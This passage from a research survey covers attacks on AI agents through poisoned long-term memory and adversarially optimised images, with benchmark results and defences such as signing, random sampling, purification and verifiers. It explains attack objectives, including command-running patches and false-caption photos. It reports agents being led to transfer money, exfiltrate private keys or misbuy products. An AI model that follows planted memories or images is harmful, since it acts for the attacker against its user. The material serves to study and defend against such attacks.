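Torres, Shrestha and Misra (July 2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that AgentPoison and MINJA rest on "impractical adversarial models", because the attacker needs access either to the store or to the agent itself. The objection is fair for a personal assistant, which takes requests only from its owner, but weaker for an agent that serves a whole hospital or an online shop, where MINJA's attacker is an ordinary user. They also complain that MemoryGraft tested only its own implementation. That seems a little harsh, since the test used MetaGPT, an existing framework,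 but it covered only one agent and a store that the attacker's code had built.

In GhostWriter, an attack by Torres and colleagues, the attacker can only send an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when its owner later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the email to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models, after loading each assistant's memory with a simulated working week. The assistants stored the poison about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

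Most of these systems store facts. The exception is ExpeL, which stores sequences of past actions. It was the least vulnerable, acting on the poison 28% to 63% of the time depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because a model treats such records as examples rather than authoritative facts. ExpeL was no safer in general, though, because it followed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time.

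Each scenario tested only the request the attacker had prepared for, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much of an assistant's other work a poisoned memory would affect.

### One poisoned tool result and five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this wider effect in *MemoryDojo*. Their attacker can add text only once, at the end of one tool result, usually during the agent's first task. The agent then works through a sequence of ordinary tasks, each in a new session, so the text can affect them only through memory. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to make a small bank transfer or recommend a particular hotel.

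The benchmark has 155 sequences built from AgentDojo's tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain (office work, travel, banking or team chat). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations. The researchers ran every sequence with five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model.

They measured the attack at three stages. Insertion succeeds if the store contains the attacker's text after the first task, whether word for word, reworded or in part. Retrieval succeeds if the memory system supplies any of that text for a later task. The later effect is the share of later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, not counting the task in which it first read the text.

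In these results, the agent never carried out the goal in a later task unless it had retrieved the poison. The later effect is therefore a product:

share of later tasks affected = retrieval rate × effect given retrieval.

For example, the single-domain sequences contain 709 tasks after the first. With the memory system A-MEM, the agent retrieved poison in 662 of them (93.4%) and carried out the attacker's goal in 312 of those 662 (47.1%). Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 44.0% (312 of 709).

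| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Insertion | Retrieval | Effect given retrieval | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Letta | A core summary, plus search results | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Memora | Facts with links to the original sessions | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
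| Graphiti | Relations between people and things | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |

Whether a memory system stores the poison is a poor guide to the eventual damage. Graphiti stored it every time but was the least affected. It keeps the full text of each session but returns only short statements of fact, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those statements left out the poisoned instruction. Letta has a core summary that the agent sees in every session, so poison in that summary reaches the agent even if it doesn't resemble the new task.

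These figures are for optimised poison, which a second language model rewrote for each memory system over several rounds, using feedback from a separate practice environment. With plain poison, A-MEM's later effect was 21.0%. The agent retrieved the optimised text only slightly more often than the plain text (93.4% against 89.8%), but obeyed it twice as often after retrieving it.

The poison also spread to new records. An agent that carries out the attacker's goal may save that session as another completed task, which can then serve as a precedent. With A-MEM and optimised poison, 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one record that had become poisoned after the first task. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction looks like an established requirement when it appears in several records.

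### What a longer history changes

The researchers added an average of 48 harmless conversations to the memory before the first task in each of the 31 mixed sequences. These runs are best compared with the same sequences without the history, not with the 44%, which comes from single-domain sequences where the poison fits the later tasks much better.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, no history | Later tasks affected, with history | Sequences affected, with history |
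|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The history helped mostly by displacing the poison from the retrieved results. The poison's retrieval rate fell from 74.4% to 44.2% in Memora and from 70.0% to 38.0% in A-MEM. Once the agent had retrieved the poison, it was about as likely to follow it as before, roughly 12% of the time in both systems. In Letta, the retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and none of the remaining retrievals had any effect. Yang and colleagues suspect that the existing memories influenced which new information Letta promoted to its core summary.

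The last column is much higher because it counts a sequence as affected if the attack works even once, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a bank transfer. The mixed sequences have 5 to 60 tasks, about 22 on average, so the attacker gets many chances. Each sequence ran four times with different goals, for a total of 124 runs. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 138 of 2,596 later tasks (5.3%), spread over 56 runs (45.2%). If every task had the same independent 5.3% chance, about 59% of the runs would have been affected. The actual share is lower because some runs had several affected tasks.

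An assistant used for a year will have far more than 48 sessions in memory, which should dilute a single poisoned text further. But these histories were general conversations, and MINJA's results suggest that harmless records help less when they don't resemble the victim's request. Real attackers can also plant more than one text.

### Filters that judge one record at a time

The obvious defence is to check each record before saving it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this with 1,227 cases on ten models. Some cases contain a single false record, for example that a company's software now runs at a new address, which belongs to the attacker. Others divide the falsehood among several records, for example that there are two systems, that the newer one is faster, and that the newer one is at a particular address. None of these records contains an instruction, but an agent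 that retrieves all three may send its next release to the attacker. A third group uses records that matter only in a certain situation, for example a rule about who should receive a copy of the month-end report.

| Type of poison | No defence | Consistency check before saving |
|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Several records that are harmful together | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| One record that waits for a situation | 76.7% | 27.8% |

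The percentages are the share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer. The check removed about nine-tenths of the damage from single false records but only a little over half from combinations. The check tests each record separately, but the harm in a combination comes from what the records imply together. A stricter filter would have to reject ordinary statements about which system is faster, which would make the memory much less useful.

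Combinations work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces at once. In 38.6% of the combination cases that Gao and colleagues traced through defences of this kind, the pieces got into the store but the agent didn't retrieve them all together. When it did, the attack worked 83.6% of the time. A defence that acts at retrieval can exploit this. Ranking records by the reliability of their source lowered the success rate of combinations to 17.0%, better than the consistency check, but barely helped against single false records, which still succeeded 43.7% of the time. Using several defences together lowered the overall success rate of attacks from 62.6% to 10.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks.

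How well a filter works also depends on how the attack is worded. When Torres and colleagues had a GPT model check their emails for prompt injection, it caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Their defence scores each new memory against a seven-point checklist, which includes its source and whether it could redirect messages, and screens memories again at retrieval. In its strictest form, it held the average attack success rate below 12% on three models and at 20% on the fourth, a small Llama model. They haven't tested it against an attacker who knows the checklist.

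### A guarantee based on random samples

Sharma argues that no fixed filter that reads only a record's content can guarantee security, because an attacker can always write fluent, relevant and false text that passes it. The alternative, SMSR, relies on where records come from and how many are bad.

In the first step, a server uses a secret key to sign every record that the agent saves through the normal route, and the agent ignores records without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, which used 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, this reduced the success rate of records written straight into the database from 93–100% to zero. Signing would block attacks that rely on the kind of write access AgentPoison assumes, unless the attacker could also use the signing server. It does nothing against MINJA, because in that attack the agent saves the poisoned records itself and the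 server signs them.

The second step deals with signed poison. The software retrieves the m closest records, draws k of them at random, and has the model answer from that sample alone. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If t of the m records are bad, the chance that a sample includes at least one is

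p = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from m. In the worst case, every such sample produces a malicious answer, and the attacker wins if this happens in at least three of the five draws. With 20 records and samples of five, the limits are as follows.

| Bad records among the 20 | Chance that a sample includes one | Guaranteed maximum success rate |
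|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

With one bad record, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, within the guarantee. In a more realistic test, an attacker used ordinary requests to make the agent write the poison, and SMSR lowered the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. But in a store with only 11 records to draw from, the guarantee for one bad record weakens to 41.5%, and the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time.

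Each request takes ten model calls instead of one, because every draw needs an answer and a verdict. Running the draws in parallel keeps the delay to about twice the normal time. The agent's accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 85%, because a random sample sometimes leaves out the record the agent needs.

A simpler defence did slightly better in the same test. It compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against it, but this method has no guarantee. The model can't know an invented company's policies without its memory, so the comparison would presumably reject many correct records too.

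SMSR's guarantee also depends on the judge and the vote. Each test question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one. A judge in a real company would have neither, and if it could still recognize malicious answers, it could block them directly. The vote can also tie, with two malicious verdicts, two correct ones and one "neither", so the guarantee holds only if ties never go to the malicious answer.

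The hardest assumption to meet is probably that only a few records are bad. To keep the guarantee near 10%, the software has to draw from about 19 records for every bad one, so three bad records require a pool of 57, many of them less relevant to the request. MINJA's attacker sends 10 or 15 requests aimed at the same victim. Even an attacker with a single chance may end up with several bad records, because an agent that follows a poisoned record can save its own actions as new records, each with a valid signature. Sharma suggests limiting how many records each user can add and rejecting near-copies of existing ones. The limit would slow down MINJA, but only rejecting near-copies would catch the agent's own copies, because they accumulate while honest users are working.

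## Image patches that make screen-reading agents run commands

An attacker can hide a harmful signal in an image, such as a wallpaper or a photo in a social media post. If an agent works from screenshots, the image can lead it to run the attacker's command. A person looking at the same screen sees only a picture, whereas an operator can at least read poisoned text in an agent's memory.

### From screenshot to action

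A screen-reading agent starts each step by taking a screenshot. It sends the screenshot to a vision-language model, along with the user's request, the developer's instructions and a record of earlier steps. An action parser then searches the model's reply for an instruction in a fixed format, such as a click at certain coordinates or a few lines of code. Other software carries out the instruction, and the next screenshot shows the result.

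Some agents also run a screen parser before passing anything to the model. It finds the buttons, icons and text on the screenshot, draws a numbered box around each, and writes a list describing them. The model can then specify a click on box 12 instead of estimating where the button is.

### Optimising a patch

The attacker picks the exact text that the model should write, for example code that opens a terminal and enters a command. They then start from an ordinary picture and use the model's weights to calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the probability of that text. They adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the probability, and repeat this thousands of times. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, express the goal as an optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified form is

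minimise L( f( p, q(s + δ) ), y ), with |δ| ≤ ε inside R and δ = 0 outside R.

Here s is the screenshot, including any boxes from the screen parser, and δ is the change to each pixel value. R is the region the attacker controls, and ε is the largest change allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so if ε is 8, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The function q resizes the screenshot to fit the model, p is all the text in the prompt, and f is the model, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss L measures how unlikely the model is to write the target text y, and would be zero if the model were certain to write it.

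The attacker can change only the original screen, but the model receives a resized copy in which neighbouring pixels may have blended together, so a pattern that works at full size can disappear. Aichberger and colleagues therefore included an approximation of the resizing in their optimisation, so that it favoured patterns that still work after resizing.

The screen parser causes further problems for the attacker. It may draw a box across the patch and overwrite some of its pixels, and the altered pixels may change what the parser detects, which would change the rest of the model's input. The attacker also can't use gradients through the parser to work out how to change the pixels, as they can through the model. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first, chose a region without boxes, and checked regularly that the parser hadn't drawn any on the patch. It never did, probably because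 the changes were small.

They stopped when the model gave every token of the target text a probability above 99%. Their two target texts had 33 and 52 tokens. If each token has a probability of exactly 99%, the model writes the whole 33-token text 72% of the time (0.99^33) and the whole 52-token text 59% of the time. These figures apply at a temperature of 1, the model's normal randomness. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the likeliest token, so the patch only has to make each target token the likeliest.

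### Malicious Image Patches

Aichberger and colleagues attacked the default agent of Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer, running on Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. Their Malicious Image Patches covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or as the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky. One target text filled the computer with junk data, and the other opened a pornographic website.

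They optimised some patches for a single request and screenshot, and others for every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. They tested both kinds on requests and screenshots not used in the optimisation. The ranges in the table cover both target texts and, except in the last row, both settings.

| Patch optimised for | Tested on | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
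| One request and screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request and screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request and screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 144 combinations | The same combinations | 100% | 90–93% |
| 144 combinations | New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 144 combinations | New requests and screens, different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
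| 144 combinations | A new request and new screens, after several steps of work | 42–67% | 38–45% |

A patch made for one screen doesn't work on another, even if only the icons have moved. Optimising over many screens solved this, but took far more computation (20,000 optimisation steps instead of 600 for the desktop). The new screens were also fairly similar to the old ones, with the patch in the same place, no icon covering it, and the post that contained it always first in the feed.

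The last row is closest to real use. The agent had to open a browser and find the website before it saw the patch, so its prompt contained a record of those actions. The patch had been optimised without that text, which is probably why it worked less often.

A single patch could also attack several models. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three Llama models together. They report results for two of the three, and on those it succeeded at least 92% of the time, including on new requests and screens. It failed on a fourth model, the pretrained version of the 90-billion-parameter model, even though it had been optimised on the instruction-tuned version.

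They counted an attack as successful when the model's reply matched the target text exactly. Their agent runs code directly from the reply, so they could reasonably expect a match to make the commands run, but other agents don't run commands as readily.

### AgentHijack and the losses along the way

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the attack through to its effect on the machine. They put 700-by-500-pixel patches on two web pages, a software project page and a copy of a Chinese developer blog. Five open agent systems visited the pages while doing four harmless jobs, such as recording which version of Python was installed. Each patch had one of 15 goals, including copying the user's private key, deleting a folder and stopping a VPN service. Testing every combination of goal, page, job and system took 600 trials.

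The researchers recorded whether the model wrote the target text, whether the action parser recognised the intended action, and whether the machine ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model | Wrote the text | Parsed as the action | Changed the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
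| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 trials | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The model failed to write the text in 93 trials. In another 225, it wrote the text, but this did not lead to the intended action. In 160 more, the agent took the action without achieving the goal. The remaining 122 trials changed the machine. In one of these, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file into the attacker's folder, and then went back to helping the user install a program.

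The biggest loss came between text and action, partly because Aguvis often surrounded the command with explanations or broke it into fragments that the action parser couldn't use. Changes to the image may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues list the text rate among their results from live pages, but elsewhere describe it as an offline measurement on stored screenshots. If it was offline, some of the 225 losses happened because the browser had cropped, compressed or slightly moved the patch, rather than because of the parser.

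After parsing, attacks failed because the agent typed into the wrong window, performed steps in the wrong order or lacked the necessary permission. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting. UI-TARS wrote the target text every time, but clicked in the wrong places and drifted from the task. Only the permission limits are a security measure. The other failures would also disrupt legitimate tasks, so making an agent more reliable could also make it easier to hijack.

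Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes, and without it the overall rate falls from 20.3% to 11.5%. The harmless jobs may also have helped the attacker, since all four required a terminal. An agent that was only reading a page might be less likely to open one.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues moved a patch away from the position it had been optimised for. The patch made the model write the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position, but in none of the 96 attempts across eight other positions. It would therefore be of little use to an attacker who can't control the page layout.

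An attacker can avoid that weakness by optimising for several positions at once. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) does this against a shopping agent that chooses among five products. The attack alters one product photo so that the model attends to it more than to the others, without targeting a particular reply. Averaged over four open models, agents chose the altered product 83.7% of the time wherever it appeared on the page, compared with about 20% for the original photo. No pixel value changed by more than 8, whereas AgentHijack allowed changes of about 32, which a person would be more likely to notice.

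### Models whose weights are secret

The main objection to both command attacks is that the researchers had the weights of the models they attacked. The strongest commercial models are closed, so an attacker would have to optimise a patch on an open model and rely on it transferring. Aichberger and colleagues' patch didn't transfer even to a model closely related to its targets. Liu and colleagues attacked each model with patches optimised on that same model, so their results don't show whether the patches transfer.

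The objection is weaker for the many agents that companies build by fine-tuning open models. Seip and Hein made altered product photos using an open model, then tested them on four fine-tuned versions without using those versions' weights. On three of them, the agent chose the altered product almost as often as it did with the original model. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% when the agent reasoned before acting, and from 80.8% to 35.0% when it didn't. A company that has only lightly adapted an open model should assume that an attacker can prepare the patch on the original.

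Seip and Hein made photos that worked on three open models at once, but the photos failed on two closed models. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the altered product about as often as the original. OpenAI and Google have since superseded these small models, so the test doesn't cover the current strongest ones. But the attack that failed only had to make an agent choose one of five products, which should be much easier than making it write a command token by token.

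Optimised images do affect closed models in another way, by making them misidentify what a picture shows. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used open models to alter pictures until those models processed them as similar to a different target picture. When five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, were asked to describe the altered pictures, their descriptions matched the target in 66.7% of cases on average. Extra reasoning seems to help little, since *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that it could not recover what the model had misperceived.

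These results are compatible with the failure of command patches. Different companies' models must recognise many of the same things in images, so a change that makes several open models mislabel a dog as a car may well do the same to a closed one. The probability of an exact line of code depends much more on the particular model and its reply format. An attacker facing a closed model would therefore do better to make the agent misread its screen than to dictate its next command.

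Attackers could also make no attempt to hide the attack. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes adding harmless-looking icons to a screenshot so that the agent clicks in the wrong place. The attacker finds good icons and positions by trial and error, without access to the model's weights. Icons developed against two different models worked equally well on other models, to within about one percentage point. A misplaced click is usually less serious than running a command.

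Attacks written in ordinary language show a similar gap between open and closed models. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), none of the prompt injections that succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 injections that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. These attacks weren't optimised images, but the results suggest that success against a weak open model is a poor guide to success against a strong closed one.

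Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The card's summary gives no separate figure for injections carried by images. A model that resists written injections very well could still be vulnerable to a patch that contains no words, because training it to distrust instructions from a web page may not protect it against altered pixels.

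Aichberger and colleagues argue that even rare successes would matter, because if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a one-in-a-million success rate would still compromise hundreds of computers. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the patch, which would then spread like a computer worm. They haven't tested this, and it would require many agents that run the same few open models and display the post in the right place.

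### Changing the image before the model sees it

An optimised patch depends on precise pixel values, so a defender can try to disturb them. The easiest method is to re-encode each screenshot as a JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered the success rate of Seip and Hein's attack on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected without an attack. But when the attacker included JPEG compression in the optimisation, the success rate rose to 53.3%.

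Purification is a more elaborate method. The defender adds random noise to the screenshot to drown out the attacker's pattern, then has a diffusion model (the kind that generates pictures by removing noise) replace the noise with plausible detail.

Lin and colleagues compared these defences on a shopping agent that ran on Qwen3-VL-8B and had to find the right product among five. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64 levels per pixel value. This change is easy to see, but people could still recognise the products. They tested one attacker who knew the agent's model but not its defence, and another who optimised the photo through the defence itself.

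| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Right choice, attacker unaware of the defence | Right choice, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification, moderate noise | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Purification, stronger noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression and random noise fail almost completely against an attacker who expects them. Purification works better, and the stronger version is probably worth using. It lowers the agent's accuracy by about two percentage points on clean pages but raises it by 23 points on attacked pages when the attacker adapts. Each attack result comes from only 60 pages, so the true rate behind the 57.5% could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues describe the rates in the last column as upper limits because a more determined attacker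 might do better.

A website's own image processing isn't a reliable defense. When Lin and colleagues shrank the altered photos to half size, compressed them and enlarged them again, an attack designed to survive such processing still succeeded 51.7% of the time against an undefended agent, down from 61.7%. An unusual compression setting gives some protection, but only until the attacker prepares for it. On photographs containing text, with much fainter changes, heavy JPEG compression kept the agent's accuracy at 66.9% against attacks prepared for lighter compression. Adding an attack prepared for heavy compression lowered the accuracy to 57.1%.

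Purification is a particular problem for agents because they often need to read small text. Diffusion models usually work on small square images, and shrinking a photograph to fit lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about the text in it by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues avoided most of this loss by cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at full size. Accuracy then fell by only 4.0 points when they took the most common answer from 20 cleaned copies, and by 10.8 points when they averaged the model's scores over four copies. Each copy took 1.4 seconds to make, so the 20-copy method needs about 28 seconds of computation per picture. Purification may now be fast enough for web pages, since four copies of a shop page take about four seconds. But Seip and Hein's objection that it is too slow for an agent that takes a screenshot at every step is still fair when the agent has to read an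 account number.

The defender can't avoid this problem by leaving the text in the image alone, because the attacker wants to alter the same pixels that the agent needs to read. An attack confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, while one confined to an equal area without text succeeded on 5%. Some purifiers try to estimate how much noise each image requires, but this did worse than using a fixed level. The estimator hardly reacted to broad, smooth changes in a photo, because they look like normal content.

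These experiments measured choices between products, and a patch that triggers commands may be more fragile. The AgentHijack patch stopped working when it moved, so randomly shifting or rescaling each screenshot might defeat it, as long as the software converts the agent's clicks back to the original coordinates. An attacker could respond by optimising the patch for many shifts, as Seip and Hein did for positions on a page. Neither study of command patches tested a defence. Aichberger and colleagues suggest random cropping, recompression and blurring, but warn that these could make the agent worse at its tasks.

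The false descriptions that transfer to closed models are harder to remove. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of cleaning their images and measured the attack's average success rate on six commercial models. It was 85.5% without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression, and still 58.7% with the best defence, a trained image cleaner called DISCO.

### Detectors and adversarial training

A detector is meant to identify altered images so that the agent can refuse them or examine them more carefully. *VALD* (2026) describes a detector that needs no extra training. A quick check passes most clean images. The system transforms each remaining image in several harmless ways, collects the model's responses and keeps what they have in common. This assumes that the transformations disrupt an attacker's pattern but leave genuine objects recognisable. *VALD* acknowledges that the method fails when the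 same mistake appears in every version. Attackers try to cause this failure when they optimise an image to survive compression and rescaling.

False alarms also add up because agents look at many screens. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean screenshots and a task involves 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Screens within a task often look alike, so in practice false alarms would probably cluster, affecting fewer tasks but interrupting those tasks repeatedly.

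Telling the model to be careful doesn't solve the problem either. Seip and Hein added a system prompt that ranks the user's instructions above anything on the page. It lowered their attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL by only 1.4 percentage points, presumably because the photo contains no competing instructions. Asking the model to reflect on its choice lowered the rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL, but by only 0.2 points on GLM-4.6V.

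Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on attacked images paired with the correct responses. Seip and Hein urge the developers of open models to try it, since every agent built on one inherits its weaknesses. Adversarial training might also make attacks easier to see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites earlier findings that images optimised against robust models tend to contain visible features of whatever the attacker wants the model to perceive.

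Training could take a lot of compute, however, because it needs a steady supply of new attack images. A single patch that worked across many screens took Aichberger and colleagues at least 20,000 optimisation steps. A developer would have to train on much weaker attacks, and the model might then resist only those. Aichberger and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken image models that seemed robust, and suggest backing up any image defence with a separate verifier. The verifier receives the user's request and the proposed action but never the screen, so a patch can't influence it.

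## Images that give an agent false beliefs

A verifier that never sees the screen can stop an agent from opening a terminal during a shopping task. It helps much less when the agent proposes a plausible action based on a false belief. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest jet ski on a classifieds site, and an altered photo might convince the agent that an expensive one is the cheapest. When the agent proposes to buy it, the proposal looks correct to the verifier.

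### A false caption on a web page

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested such attacks on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a shop and a discussion forum. They wrote 200 tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can alter one of their own pictures, changing each pixel value by up to 16 of 256 levels. The picture fills less than 5% of the page the agent sees. Every run started where the agent would encounter the picture, so the results don't account for the chance that it never reaches it.

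Some of the agents used a captioner, a vision-language model that describes each picture in words for the larger model that chooses the actions. Captioners often run on the user's own computer and have public weights, so an attacker can optimise a picture against the captioner even if the larger model is secret. In one test, the captioner's description of a jet ski in a driveway included a price of $500, although the listed price was $3,500.

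The attacker reached the goal in 67% of tasks when GPT-4V chose the actions and in 31% when GPT-4o did. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to untrusted text. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

Both figures include captions that gave false descriptions and captions that gave orders, for example to upvote a post before doing anything else. When a captioner writes out an order, the picture acts as a prompt injection. Text injected into the page worked on GPT-4o 40% of the time, not much more often than the altered picture.

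Wu and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't require access to the agent's weights. They used four versions of CLIP, an open model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings, and altered each picture until CLIP matched it with a false description ("a white phone") instead of the true one ("a black phone"). The table compares the attacks on GPT-4o.

| How GPT-4o learns what the picture shows | Model the attacker optimises against | Captions with the attacker's content | Attacker's goal reached |
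|---|---|---|---|
| A separate captioner describes it | The captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o captions it first | CLIP | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-4o sees only the screenshot | CLIP | No captions | 10% |

The attack is weakest on a plain screenshot, partly because the picture is small and other text on the page describes the real product. In a simplified test that included such text, enlarging the picture relative to the screen raised the attack's success rate from 13% to 38%. Phone apps, where one photo can fill much of the view, may therefore be more vulnerable than desktop pages.

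### Tracing the error through the agent

Wu and colleagues treat an agent as a network of parts that pass messages. For each message, they calculate how often the attacker would succeed if every later part followed it perfectly. The captioner's messages score 0.92. The score falls to 0.31 after GPT-4o reads them and chooses its actions, so GPT-4o resisted about two-thirds of the corrupted captions. The drop in score across a part measures how much protection it adds. A part that also reads the attacked page can raise the score again.

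They used this method on two kinds of agent that use extra computation to check their own work. In a reflection agent, an evaluator reviews the finished attempt and, if it rejects it, writes advice for a second try. In a tree-search agent, the main model proposes several actions and a value function scores them. The table gives the attack success rate on GPT-4o, which was 31% without reflection or tree search.

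| Added part | Only the main model gets the false caption | Both get it | Only the added part gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator (reflection) | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function (tree search) | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An evaluator with a clean caption rejected many of the bad attempts. It accepted first attempts that served the attacker in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added another 7%. With the false caption, it accepted such first attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some attempts that did not serve the attacker and gave advice that favoured the attacker, and second attempts then added about 15%. Tree search failed in a similar way. The main model sometimes proposed the attacker's action as an unlikely alternative, and the misled value function gave that action the highest score.

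The middle column is probably the most realistic, because both parts normally read the same page. Its increases over 31% are small, roughly 10 to 14 tasks out of 200, and some of that could be chance. The last column is better evidence that a reviewer can do harm, because the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% of tasks even though the main model had only clean captions.

### Tests on later agents

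Wu and colleagues' attack has not worked well on other agents. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested it alongside newer attacks on the same tasks and found that it rarely made the web agent SeeAct select the attacker's target. A likely reason is that it relies on a caption or other text to carry the falsehood to the model that acts. WebMirage, the paper's own attack, worked better because it also accounts for how the agent turns what it sees into an action on the page. WebMirage was least successful on home services, where, for example, a request for an experienced babysitter depends on facts that a photo doesn't show.

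Captioners are still easy to deceive. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changed 7 of the 577 small squares that a captioner divides an image into, and produced the intended caption 94% to 96% of the time. Jia and colleagues' altered pictures also often deceived current commercial models. However, these tests measured descriptions rather than actions, and GPT-4o acted on only some of the false descriptions it received.

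*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested whether altered product photos could change what an agent buys. The agents had to choose the cheaper of two products, and the attacker altered the photo of the more expensive one but left the printed prices correct. Two agents built on open models chose the more expensive product 82% and 79% of the time, compared with 4% when the photos were unaltered. Photos prepared using open models also worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35% to 41% of the time, but these models date from 2024 and each trial involved only a single choice. The attacker also had to know the page layout, because part of the optimisation targeted the click coordinates.

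The agents' explanations offer some evidence of what went wrong. In 45% of the successful attacks that Qian and Kang inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but argued that the product looked like the basic option or better value. In another 30% it ignored the price, and in the rest it attached the neighbouring product's price to the item. Models can invent such explanations afterwards, so the explanations don't prove that the photo changed a belief about price. The attack may simply have made the agent more likely to click.

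### An altered photo in long-term memory

An agent's false belief about a web page normally ends with the session. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) tried to make a false belief persist across sessions by attacking a shopping assistant's long-term memory. The assistant stores photos that users upload and retrieves the five memories that best fit each new request. In Qian's example, an altered photo of a living room carries a hidden association with one furniture brand. When the user later asks for a desk, the assistant retrieves the photo and recommends that brand. The photo contains no instruction, unlike much of the text that attackers plant in agents' memories.

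The attacker looks for a small change to the photo that minimises

retrieval loss + 1.0 × concept loss + 0.1 × visibility loss.

The retrieval loss is low if the photo ranks above other memories for 100 requests that the user might make. The concept loss is low if the photo's embedding is close to the embedding of the attacker's target, such as the brand. The visibility loss measures how different the photo looks to a person, and no pixel value may change by more than 8 levels.

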